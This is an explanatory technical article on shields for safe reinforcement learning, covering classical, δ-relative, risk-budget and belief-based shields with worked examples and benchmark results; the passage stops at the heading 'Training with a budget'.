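# Probabilistic and partially observable shielding in stochastic environments

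## What a shield does, and how chance and hidden state change its task

A shield is a program that checks an agent's actions while the agent runs, and blocks or replaces those that would break a stated safety requirement. The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, its environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and over many attempts the program moves towards behaviour that earns a high total reward. Early in training, an agent tries actions more or less at random to find out what they do, and some of them do harm. A trained agent is not guaranteed to be safe either, because if a crash is only a large negative reward, the agent can still learn to risk one to gain other rewards.

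*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to make reinforcement learning safer: reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function that constrains learning, and shielding, which means blocking unsafe actions at run time. Shields were first developed for reactive systems, which are programs such as controllers that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents. Shields are appealing largely because they don't depend on how the agent works inside. A shield needs a safety requirement and a model of the environment, but the agent itself can be a neural network that nobody understands.

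### The model and the requirement

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, including an initial state s₀, and a finite set of actions. Taking action a in state s leads to each next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. For example, when a drone in a grid of cells chooses "north", it moves to the cell to the north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it into an adjacent building.

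A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In its most general form, it takes the whole history of states and actions and returns a probability for each available action. Some states are unsafe, such as the cell with the building, and the safety requirement is that the agent should not reach them. Engineers can express requirements about sequences ("once open, the valve stays open for three seconds") in the same way by adding some memory to the state, so that breaking the requirement means entering an unsafe state. If some risk is acceptable, the requirement includes a safety threshold ν, and the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s₀ must be at most ν.

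The model can leave out whatever does not affect safety. To keep a taxi from colliding, a shield needs the positions of the cars but not a record of which passengers the taxi has already collected. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that leaving out such details shrinks the model exponentially, since every pick-up point would otherwise double the number of states. In their experiments, the reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. However, the shield's guarantees hold only for the model, so the shield does not protect against a way to crash that the model leaves out.

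### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places where a shield can act. A preemptive shield computes the list of safe actions before the agent chooses, and the agent picks one of them. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses, passing the action on if it is safe and substituting a safe one if it isn't. Later papers mostly call them pre-shields and post-shields.

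The difference between pre-shields and post-shields hardly matters for the guarantees, because each can be converted into the other. In the conversion given by Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the pre-shield lists exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield requires only a rule for replacing a choice that is not on the list, and they replace it with the agent's own choice restricted to the safest actions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses the same conversion and recommends keeping the agent's action whenever it is on the list.

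The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield matters more for learning. A pre-shield is simple to attach to several common algorithms, because they have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Where no such version exists, a post-shield is easier, and it also works on a trained agent with a fixed policy. But if a post-shield is used during training, someone has to decide what the agent should learn when the shield overrules an action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either penalising the rejected action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. Under the second rule, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because it isn't penalised for them. Even penalties don't ensure that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

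### The classical shield

Alshiekh and colleagues design their shield for the worst case. The designer supplies the safety requirement and an abstraction, which is a coarse description of what can happen after each action, without probabilities. The abstraction must include every event that can occur, though it may also include some that never do. Together, the requirement and the abstraction define a game in which the environment plays against the agent, and the agent loses if the play ever enters an unsafe state.

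An algorithm solves this game backwards. It first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. Then it adds every state where the environment can respond to any action with a move that leads to a dangerous state, and it repeats this step until it finds no more. The agent can stay safe forever from any of the remaining states, so game theorists call them the winning region. The shield permits an action if all its possible outcomes lie in that region.

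A water tank example from the same paper shows why the backward computation is useful. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, so from 94 litres the tank could reach its limit before the valve may close again. A level of 94 litres is itself safe, but the shield blocks opening the valve there because no later action could then rule out an overflow.

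Alshiekh and colleagues prove two things about such a shield. It is correct, which means that no unsafe state ever occurs and that the agent always has at least one action left. It also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only where permitting it could lead to a violation that the shield could no longer prevent. Heck and colleagues restate both properties for MDPs in terms of policies:

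- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the policy that results after the shield's corrections meets the threshold.
- Strong permissiveness: a policy that meets the threshold without help passes through the shield unchanged.

When the threshold ν is zero, the classical shield achieves both by checking only the current state and the proposed action. The reason this works matters because the rest of the subject deals with cases where it no longer holds.

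The shield is safe because the run starts in the winning region, every state there has a permitted action, and no permitted action can lead outside it. The shield is also permissive, in that it never interferes with a policy that has zero probability of reaching an unsafe state. If it blocked an action that such a policy might take in a state it can reach, that action could lead outside the winning region, where every continuation has a positive probability of reaching an unsafe state. The policy would then have a positive probability of reaching one too, which contradicts the assumption.

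Both arguments rely on the fact that a total risk is zero exactly when no step adds to it. The shield therefore doesn't need to record what the agent did earlier or consider what the agent would have done if chance had taken the run elsewhere. A threshold of 0.1 allows some risk, which can be divided between earlier and later steps and between the different ways a run can go. The current state alone doesn't show how much of that risk the agent has already used.

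### What chance does to the classical shield

The classical shield treats likely and unlikely accidents the same way. It blocks an action if the action can lead to an unsafe state with any positive probability, however small, and no later action can undo that.

How much a classical shield restricts an agent depends on the environment and on the agent. Heck and colleagues measured this on benchmarks where some policy can reduce the risk to zero, so the shield can permit some actions. In a corridor of 5 by 3 cells with slippery ground and a pit, an agent that optimised reward without regard to safety kept only 2% of its choices. In one drone delivery task, a similar agent kept 21%. In a power management problem it kept 77%, and an agent trained to prefer safe choices kept 98%. These models are small, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a shield would intervene in a real system, but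 they show that a shield that is as permissive as possible at zero risk can still block nearly all of an agent's choices.

Könighofer and colleagues show how a shield's risk limit affects what an agent learns. Their simulated drone delivers a package past some buildings, and in each cell the wind blows it off course with a probability of 5%. They trained it with shields that limited the probability of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. With either positive limit, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. With a limit of zero, it flew around the buildings and ended with a lower reward. The drone also learned faster with either positive limit than with no shield.

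The other, more basic difficulty is that in many environments no action is free of risk. A drone can't rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically, and any motor or sensor may fail. Jansen and colleagues note that without randomness each state is either absolutely safe or unsafe, while with randomness there are states in which every action carries a large risk but one is still safer than the others. A shield that permits only zero-risk actions would block every action in such a state. Its designer must then relax the requirement or define a fallback, such as braking, landing, or taking one of the least risky actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a fallback in its definition of a shield. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits those whose safety is close to that of the safest one.

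Risk also accumulates over time. If each step carries an unavoidable one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident, the probability of at least one accident is about 63% after 1,000 steps and 1 over an endless run. A requirement that covers all of time is then almost as strict as the classical one, so designers often limit the requirement to the next h steps, where h is the length of the mission, the battery life or the time an emergency procedure takes.

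### Minimal and maximal risk

When risk is a matter of degree, a shield needs a way to measure it. The minimal risk of a state s, V_min(s), is the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. The maximal risk, V_max(s), is the highest such probability. Both depend only on the environment. The agent's actual risk lies between them, but it can't be calculated without knowing the agent's policy.

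The discussion from here on uses a small example whose values Heck and colleagues compute. A vehicle passes two junctions and then a crossing. At each junction it can take a careful action, which always brings it safely to the next place, or a risky one, which causes a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise has the same result. At the crossing it has no choice of action and crashes with probability 0.1.

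For every unsafe state the risk is 1. For a state where the run has ended safely it is 0. Every other state satisfies an equation that passes risk back from its successors:

V_min(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_min(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the equation for V_max. Value iteration, the standard way to solve such equations, starts with 1 for the unsafe states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applies the equation to every state. After k rounds, the values are the minimal (or maximal) risks of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. For the vehicle, the values stop changing after three rounds.

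| Round | Minimal risk, first junction | Minimal risk, second junction | Minimal risk, crossing | Maximal risk, first junction | Maximal risk, second junction | Maximal risk, crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

In the first round, only the crossing has a minimal risk above zero, because the careful action is safe for one step at both junctions. The crossing's risk then moves back one place per round. In round two, the careful action at the second junction has a risk of 0.1 and the risky one has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, so the minimum is 0.1. In round three, the minimum at the first junction becomes 0.1 in the same way. The maximal risk increases with each junction further back from the crossing, because the reckless policy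 adds a gamble at each one. At the first junction it is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271.

In larger models with loops, the computed risks may approach their final values from below without reaching them, so a shield built on an unfinished computation would understate the long-run risk. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield must use upper bounds when exact values are unavailable. For a fixed horizon of h steps, however, h rounds give the exact answer in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

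The classical shield doesn't work in this example. The minimal risk is 0.1 at every place on the route, so the winning region contains none of them and even the careful actions fail the shield's test. No shield could reduce the risk below 0.1, because the crossing is unavoidable. The total risk is 0.1 if the agent takes the careful action twice, 0.19 if it takes one risky action, and 0.271 if it takes two. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent can therefore take the risky action at either junction, but not at both.

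### When the agent cannot see the state

So far we have assumed that the shield has access to the current state, but often it doesn't. An aircraft that taxis by camera can only estimate its distance from the centreline, using a neural network that reads the images and is sometimes wrong. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) starts from this case. A shield that treats the network's output as the truth may approve an action that is safe at the reported position but dangerous at the real one.

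The model for such settings is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a finite set of observations and the probability O(z | s) that the agent receives observation z when the true state is s. The state changes as before, but the agent sees only the observations. Its policy can therefore depend only on its past actions and observations, as can a shield that shares its sensors.

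The agent can summarise that history in a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states: b(s) is the probability that the true state is s, given all actions and observations so far. Bayes' rule updates it. After action a and observation z, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum runs over the old states s, and ∝ means that the agent divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. The agent first predicts where its action has taken it, then reweights each possible state by how likely the observation is in that state.

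Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the way with probability 0.1, and driving into it is the unsafe event. A sensor gives the reading "clear" with probability 0.95 if the way is clear and with probability 0.2 if it is blocked. The vehicle waits and takes one reading, which comes out "clear". The obstacle stays where it is, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the reweighting gives

0.1 · 0.2 / (0.1 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 0.023

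One reading has cut the probability of an obstacle from 10% to a little over 2%. A reading of "blocked" would have raised it to 64%.

The belief support is a cruder summary of the same history. It is the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero, meaning the states that the agent can't rule out. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build their shields on it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Updating the support doesn't require probabilities. A state belongs to the new support if it can produce the observation and some state in the old support can lead to it under the chosen action. A designer who knows which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are, can therefore still compute the support. There are also finitely many supports, but infinitely many beliefs. In the obstacle example, the support is "clear",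 "blocked" or both, while the probability of an obstacle can be any number between 0 and 1.

The vehicle's belief support still contains both states after the reading, because a blocked way produces the reading "clear" one time in five. A hundred further readings of "clear" would make the obstacle extremely improbable but leave the support unchanged. This is not a defect if the risk threshold is zero, because only the support matters then. Carr and colleagues use the result that when some policy meets a zero-risk requirement from one belief, the requirement can be met from every other belief with the same support. An obstacle with a probability of 2% is then as good a reason to stop as one with a probability of 60%. If the requirement tolerates some risk, it is a defect, because the shield needs the probability that the support discards.

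### Four promises and four questions

When chance or hidden state makes the classical guarantee impossible or impractical, a shield can offer one of four others that designers have proposed. Jansen and colleagues' δ-shield ensures that no action the agent takes is much riskier than the safest one available. A shield with a risk budget keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state below a fixed threshold over the whole run. Carr and colleagues require zero risk in every state the agent might be in, which their shield enforces by keeping the belief support inside a winning region. Scarbro and Mangal allow an action if, given what the agent has observed, it is safe with at least a set probability. Researchers move between these views; Sebastian Junges, for example, co-wrote the δ-shield paper, the belief-support paper and the paper on Heck and colleagues' framework. The views differ on whether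 limiting the risk of each action bounds the risk of a whole run, whether designers can trust the probabilities in the model, how much hidden state restricts the agent and adds to computing time, and how useful a bound of, say, 5% on the probability of a crash is to the people who rely on it.

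## The case for blocking actions much riskier than the safest one

Every action on the two-junction route carries a risk of at least 10%, so raising the classical shield's limit from zero to 5% would still block them all. Jansen and colleagues conclude from states like these that a shield shouldn't judge actions by an absolute limit.

Suppose the designers of an autonomous taxi cap the probability of a collision at 0.5%, a figure that Jansen and colleagues use as an example. If the taxi reaches a state where its best manoeuvre has a 5% risk and its worst has a 50% risk, the cap rejects both and does not distinguish between them. The δ-shield compares each action with the safest one available in the same state, so it can allow the 5% manoeuvre and block the 50% one.

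### The rule

Let r(s, a) be the minimal risk of action a in state s. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes a now and then acts as safely as possible. The lowest r(s, a) among the available actions is the minimal risk of the state itself, V_min(s). The δ-shield allows a if

δ · r(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 1, only actions exactly as safe as the safest one pass. With δ = 0, the left side is always zero and the shield blocks nothing. For values in between, an action may be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one, so δ = 0.5 allows twice the risk and δ = 0.1 allows ten times. A higher δ therefore means a stricter shield.

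The shield always permits the safest action, since multiplying that action's risk by a number no greater than 1 can't increase it. The agent therefore always has a permitted action, provided that it had one without the shield. Jansen and colleagues also prove that the shield leaves the minimal risk of every state unchanged, because the safest policy uses only safest actions, which the shield never removes. This lets a designer work out the permitted actions for one state without knowing what the shield will block in the others, which saves a good deal of computing time.

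At each junction in the example, the careful action has a minimal risk of 0.1 and the risky one has 0.19. With δ = 0.5, the shield compares 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.095 with 0.1 and allows the risky action at both junctions. Any δ up to about 0.526 allows it at both and any higher value blocks it at both, so no value of δ lets the agent take the risky action once but not twice.

### Ratios, differences and fixed limits

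When the safest action has no risk, the right side of the rule is zero, so for any positive δ the shield blocks every action with any risk, even if that risk is one in a million. In such a state the δ-shield is the same as the classical shield. Heck and colleagues observed this in their 2026 comparison, where the rule allowed no risky choices on any benchmark.

They also tested an additive variant, which limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. It allows an action if r(s, a) − V_min(s) is at most δ, so here a larger δ makes the shield more lenient. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents a software tool for computing shields. Its relative rule compares probabilities of staying safe instead of risks, and blocks an action if its probability is below λ times the best one available. If the safest action is certain to be safe and λ is 0.95, the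 agent may still take a 5% risk.

The simplest alternative is a fixed limit on the minimal risk of each action. The table shows the highest risk each rule permits for a given risk of the safest action.

| Risk of the safest action | Ratio of risks (δ = 0.5) | Difference of risks (δ = 0.05) | Ratio of safety probabilities (λ = 0.95) | Fixed limit (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
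| 1% | 2% | 6% | 5.95% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 14.5% | no action passes |
| 50% | 100% | 55% | 52.5% | no action passes |

The bottom row is the more worrying one for the original rule. If the safest action has a 50% risk, a δ of 0.5 permits an action that is certain to end in a crash. The rule allows the most extra risk where the danger is greatest, which is hard to reconcile with its purpose. Jansen and colleagues partly address this by letting δ vary from state to state and suggesting that the agent be restricted to the safest actions in critical situations. This fixes the bottom row but can't fix the top one, where δ = 0 permits everything and every other value permits no risk.

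In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) used a shield that allows an action if the highest achievable probability of meeting the safety requirement afterwards exceeds a fixed threshold λ. They tested it with λ = 0.9999 on a simulated car turning left at a junction without traffic lights, where another car and a pedestrian may cross its path. The car could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate.

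In 10,000 simulated runs with both the other car and the pedestrian present, an agent trained without a shield collided in 0.96% of runs, and one that followed hand-written rules collided in 3.62%. The shielded agent had no collisions but crossed more slowly, taking about 28 time steps on average, against 22 for the unshielded agent. An agent that picked at random among the permitted actions also had no collisions, so the safety came from the shield rather than from learning. The test is too small to confirm the threshold. If the true collision rate were exactly one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 runs would still have no collisions about 37% of the time.

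Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can reach states where no action meets the threshold. It then follows the safest policy until an action meets it again. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) build a similar fallback into TempestPy, a Python library that connects the TEMPEST tool to standard reinforcement learning software. The user sets a fixed risk limit, and if no action meets it, the agent may choose only among the actions with the lowest risk.

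Such a fallback mostly answers the objection that a fixed limit can leave the agent with no permitted action. The remaining difference is that the agent has less freedom in bad states than it would under a relative rule. Suppose the limit is 5% and the two safest actions have risks of 10% and 10.1%. The fallback permits only the first, while a relative rule with any reasonable setting permits both. This hardly matters unless the agent spends much of its time in such states, as a drone in constant wind might.

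### Building the shield

Each of these rules requires the minimal risk of every action, but for most interesting environments the model is far too large to compute it directly. Much of the work by Jansen and colleagues addresses this problem. They consider a network of places and connections where one agent, called the avatar, moves among several agents it doesn't control, called adversaries. The avatar earns rewards by visiting certain connections, for instance to collect a package, and must not collide with an adversary.

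To construct the shield, Jansen and colleagues first observe each adversary in small networks and count which way it goes. Counting separately for every combination of positions would take far too much data, so they group the avatar's positions into zones relative to the adversary, such as "near" or "to the north". The estimated probability of a move is the share of cases in which the adversary made it. For example, if an adversary at some crossing went north in 30 of 40 cases when the avatar was near and to the north, that move's estimated probability is 0.75. Any error in these estimates carries over to the shield. The same zones apply to larger networks, so one round of observation can be used for many maps.

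The safety-relevant model is an MDP whose states record only each agent's position and which agent moves next, not which rewards remain. For the classic PAC-MAN maze, it has about 10¹² states, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full game.

A model of 10¹² states is still too large to analyse all at once. The authors therefore compute risks only over the next ten steps, using a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in a given model. The short horizon limits how much errors in the adversary models can add up. It also shrinks the problem, because only some of the states can be reached from any one position in ten steps, and the designer can ignore adversaries too far away to matter. Since each state's permitted actions don't depend on what the shield blocks elsewhere, the work can be split into many separate computations of about a million states each and run in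 parallel.

The model grows fastest with the number of adversaries, so Jansen and colleagues calculate the risk from each adversary separately and then combine the results, treating collisions with different adversaries as independent events. If the risk from one is 0.1 and from another 0.2, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.28.

This shortcut can understate the danger. Each separate calculation assumes that the avatar will evade that one adversary as well as possible, but a single policy may not be able to evade them all. For example, if an avatar is in a corridor with an adversary closing in from each end, it could escape either one alone by turning away, so both separate risks might be zero. The combined risk would then also be calculated as zero, although the avatar is trapped.

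The designer stores the resulting risks in a lookup table, which the shield reads at each decision. Because the table holds risks rather than a list of allowed actions, δ can change during a run without any new computation. Jansen and colleagues use this when an overly cautious shield keeps the avatar from making progress. They lower δ slightly, which permits a few more actions, and restore the old value as soon as progress resumes. This is a sensible way to break a stalemate, but it makes the shield most permissive when the agent is stuck, whether or not the extra risk is worth taking.

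### PAC-MAN and the warehouse

The first experiments, in the 2018 paper, used simple learning agents. In PAC-MAN, the avatar collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. It gains 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. The agents trained for 300 games, with or without a shield, and the figures below come from that training.

| Maze size and number of ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Time to compute the shield |
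|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.5 hours |

With one ghost, the shield turned a very poor player into a good one. With four, the shielded avatar scored much higher because it survived longer and collected more dots, but it never won. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep the avatar from being surrounded. Treating each ghost separately may also have contributed, because it understates the risk when ghosts surround the avatar.

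In the second case study, a fork-lift truck carried packages to a warehouse exit while other trucks did the same. The researchers varied how many crossings the shield covered, beginning with those closest to the crowded exit. Without a shield, the truck completed its task in 16% of episodes. Shielding two crossings raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%, but shielding more had little further effect. A designer with limited computing time can thus get most of the benefit by shielding a few dangerous places.

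These results show that the shield helps a weak learner survive long enough to learn. They are weaker evidence that it guarantees safety, because scores and win rates mix avoiding collisions with finishing the task, and an unshielded agent trained for 300 games is easy to outperform.

### Looking ahead during the run

Computing the table in advance takes hours, and the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) instead computes the risks while the agent is running. It uses the fact that many agents don't need to decide at every step. A robot that has entered a corridor has no choice to make until it reaches the other end, and the shield can use that time to work out the risks of the next decision.

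As soon as the agent commits to a corridor, the program builds a small MDP. It covers everything the adversaries might do while the agent travels along the corridor, and everything that could happen within a fixed number of steps after the agent's next decision. A model checker then calculates the minimal risk of each option at the far end, and the shield applies the same relative δ rule as before. Könighofer and colleagues keep this rule because a fixed threshold might block every option.

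The initial risks are averages over all the places where the adversaries might be by then. An option could look acceptable because an adversary will probably be elsewhere, but still be dangerous if the adversary is nearby. So when an adversary makes a choice, the program recalculates the risks from the new situation if time allows.

They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, where the snakes must avoid each other. Looking ahead 17 steps took less than a second in all 200 measurements. By comparison, they note that Jansen and colleagues needed six hours to compute a ten-step shield for a different game on a map of similar size. The computing time grows exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps it averaged more than ten seconds. With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent won about 96% of its games and the unshielded one about 54%, and the shielded agent lost no games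 to collisions during training.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an extended version by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), describes several limits of the method. It has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent may reach its next decision before the computation finishes, and it must then be able to wait. If the agent has to decide at every step, there is almost no time to compute and the small models become large. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can also reach a situation in which every option is bad.

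In most of the same paper's experiments, agents trained with a shield learned policies that behaved less safely than those learned without one, because shielded agents rarely had collisions to learn from. Könighofer and colleagues tried to compensate by giving the agent a negative reward for each blocked action, but the final policies were still mostly less safe. Training an agent with a shield and then removing the shield may therefore leave the agent less safe than training it without one.

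### Several risky choices in a row

An action's minimal risk assumes that the agent is as careful as possible afterwards, but the δ rule doesn't require this. Jansen and colleagues concede that "a sequence of bad choices" can still violate the safety requirement with high probability. With δ = 0.5, the vehicle in the example is allowed to gamble at both junctions, and its total risk is 0.271 if it does. Heck and colleagues later proved that no δ strictly between 0 and 1 prevents excessive risk in every environment.

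Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter rule that blocks an action if its risk would exceed a fixed limit, assuming the agent makes the worst possible choice at every later step. With a limit of 0.2, this rule works well for the vehicle. At the first junction, it allows the careful action, which has a worst-case risk of 0.19, and blocks the risky one, which has 0.271. It allows both actions at the second junction, but the total risk still can't exceed 0.19. With a limit of 0.15, however, the rule blocks both actions at the first junction, even though an agent that always takes the careful action has a total risk of only 0.1. Jansen and colleagues rejected the rule because it can restrict the agent too much or leave it without any permitted action.

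Four of the five authors returned to the question in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The shields they describe there use a fixed limit per action, but still ignore earlier risks. In their example, an agent meets its requirement if it takes a certain risky action at most once in four steps, but the shield allows that action every time. They acknowledge and accept this, arguing that a shield that counts earlier risks would be hard to compute and would restrict the agent because of dangers it has already escaped.

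A vehicle that takes the riskier action at the first junction and survives faces the same choices and risks from then on as one that drove carefully, so a shield based only on future risk should treat them the same way. But an operator who sends out a thousand vehicles and promises that no more than 20% will crash should expect about 271 crashes, instead of 200, if every vehicle takes the riskier action twice.

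## The case for a fixed risk allowance over the whole run

To guarantee that no more than 20% of the vehicles will crash, a shield has to limit the probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state. Most people also mean this probability when they ask how safe a system is. A taxi passenger, for example, cares more about the chance of a collision on the journey than about whether each manoeuvre was at most twice as risky as the best alternative.

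The δ-shield can't enforce a limit on risk over the whole run because it doesn't track the risks a vehicle has already taken. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this by making the remaining risk budget part of the state. The shield can then permit different actions for two vehicles at the same junction if their budgets differ. The agent trains in this extended model, where any policy it learns stays within the limit.

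### Dividing the budget

A state of the extended model is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is the risk budget, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call the safety level. A run starts with q equal to the safety threshold ν. At each step the agent chooses an action a and assigns a budget q(s′) to every state s′ that may come next. The budgets must meet two conditions:

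- On average they may not exceed the current budget: Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q.
- Each must cover the minimal risk of its state: q(s′) ≥ V_min(s′).

The limit on the average stops the agent from creating extra budget. The lower limit keeps it out of states where even the safest policy would exceed its remaining budget. An unsafe state has a minimal risk of 1, so the agent must always set aside a budget of 1 for a crash.

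Within these conditions, the agent can assign its budget where it is most useful. Suppose a safe action leads with equal probability to a road with a risky shortcut or to one without, and the minimal risk on each is 0.1. An agent with a budget of 0.2 can assign 0.3 to the road with the shortcut and 0.1 to the other, since the average is still 0.2. The agent can therefore have more budget partway through a run than it had at the start.

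This freedom is the main difference from earlier methods that added a budget to the state. Sauté RL, for example, subtracts costs from an allowance as they occur in each run. If a crash counts as a cost of 1, an allowance of 0.2 in every run rules out crashes. A probability threshold is less strict because it allows some runs to end in a crash as long as enough others don't.

The agent may also choose its actions at random, and the condition on the average then applies to the mix of actions. Any permitted mix can be built from permitted mixes of one or two actions, so the shield offers only those.

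### Upper bounds on the minimal risk

The agent needs to know the minimal risk of each state before it can assign budgets, but ordinary value iteration can understate that risk. Linear programming gives exact values but is inefficient in practice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use interval iteration, one of several "sound" versions of value iteration that also produce an upper bound.

Interval iteration applies the usual equation to two sets of estimates. One set starts at 0 for every state that isn't unsafe and rises, while the other starts at 1 and falls. The true value always lies between them, and the program stops when the gap is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε. At the first junction of the vehicle's route, the estimates are 0 and 1 after two rounds, and both are 0.1 after three. Before it starts iterating, the program has to find the states where the agent can stay forever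 without risk and set their estimates to 0, because the falling estimate could otherwise stay at 1.

The shield then uses the upper bound, β(s), in place of V_min(s). Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also require that applying the equation to β again does not raise any value. Every state then has an action that leads to next states whose average β is no higher than the current one. An agent whose budget is at least β(s) can take that action and give each next state a budget equal to that state's β, so it always has an action that fits its budget.

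### The two junctions with a budget of 0.2

At the first junction the vehicle has a budget of 0.2. If it takes the risky action, it crashes with probability 0.1, and the crash needs a budget of 1. The budget x that remains if it survives must satisfy

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · x ≤ 0.2

so x is at most 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.111. At the second junction the risky action has a minimal risk of 0.19, which is more than the vehicle has left. It can't take that action every time, but it can take it occasionally. If it does so with probability λ and is careful otherwise, its risk from there on is 0.1 + 0.09 · λ. This stays within 0.111 as long as λ is no more than about 0.12.

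If the vehicle takes the careful action at the first junction, the whole risk allowance of 0.2 remains. The second risky action uses 0.19 of the allowance, so the vehicle can take that action every time.

Suppose all of the operator's thousand vehicles take the risky action at the first junction, and the survivors use up the rest of their risk budget at the second. About 100 crash at the first junction. Of the 900 that survive, about 111 take the risky action again, and 11 of them crash. About 889 reach the crossing, where another 89 crash. The total is 200, exactly what the operator promised. A rule of "no more than one risky action" would have forbidden the 111 second attempts, even though the threshold allows them.

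The budget also works with a threshold of 0.15, where the worst-case rule considered by Jansen and colleagues fails. The agent can take the careful action at the first junction, keep its full budget, and then take the risky action at the second junction with a probability of up to about 56%.

### Why every policy is safe, and when the best one survives

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if a policy in the extended model depends only on the current state and budget, its probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most ν. They use induction on n to show that from any state with budget q, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most q. This holds for n = 0 because the probability is zero in a safe state, and an unsafe state has a budget of 1. The risk over n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step risks from the next states. If the claim holds for n steps,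 none of these risks exceeds its state's budget, and the budgets average at most q, so the claim also holds for n + 1 steps. It therefore holds for any number of steps, and so for the whole run.

The proof doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so the agent meets the threshold throughout training, even when it is untrained and picks randomly among its permitted options. The result requires a finite model with correct probabilities for everything that affects safety, and a computed bound β for the initial state that is no higher than ν.

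Restricting the agent to its safest actions would be an easy way to achieve safety alone, so the paper also examines how much reward the agent loses by using the shield. It compares the agent with the best policy that meets the threshold, including policies that depend on the whole history. History matters because rewards are discounted, so they count for less the later they come, while a late crash counts as much as an early one. Because of this difference, the best safe policy may need to remember the past. In the extended model, the budget acts as that memory.

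If β equals the true minimal risk, the best policy in the extended model achieves as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. This is because the agent can imitate any safe policy by giving each next state a budget equal to the actual risk of following that policy from there, and these budgets satisfy both conditions.

If β is only an upper bound, the reward approaches the best possible value as β approaches the true minimal risk, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below ν. The vehicle example shows why this condition is needed. When the threshold equals the vehicle's minimal risk of 0.1 and the computed bound is 0.1001, no budget is large enough to start the run, although a safe policy exists. With a threshold of 0.2, such a small error hardly matters.

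These results require the agent to output both its actions and how it would divide its budget between the different ways the run can go. Heck and colleagues try to shield any agent without using this second output, and they prove that no such shield can always both enforce the threshold and leave every safe policy unchanged.

### Training with a budget

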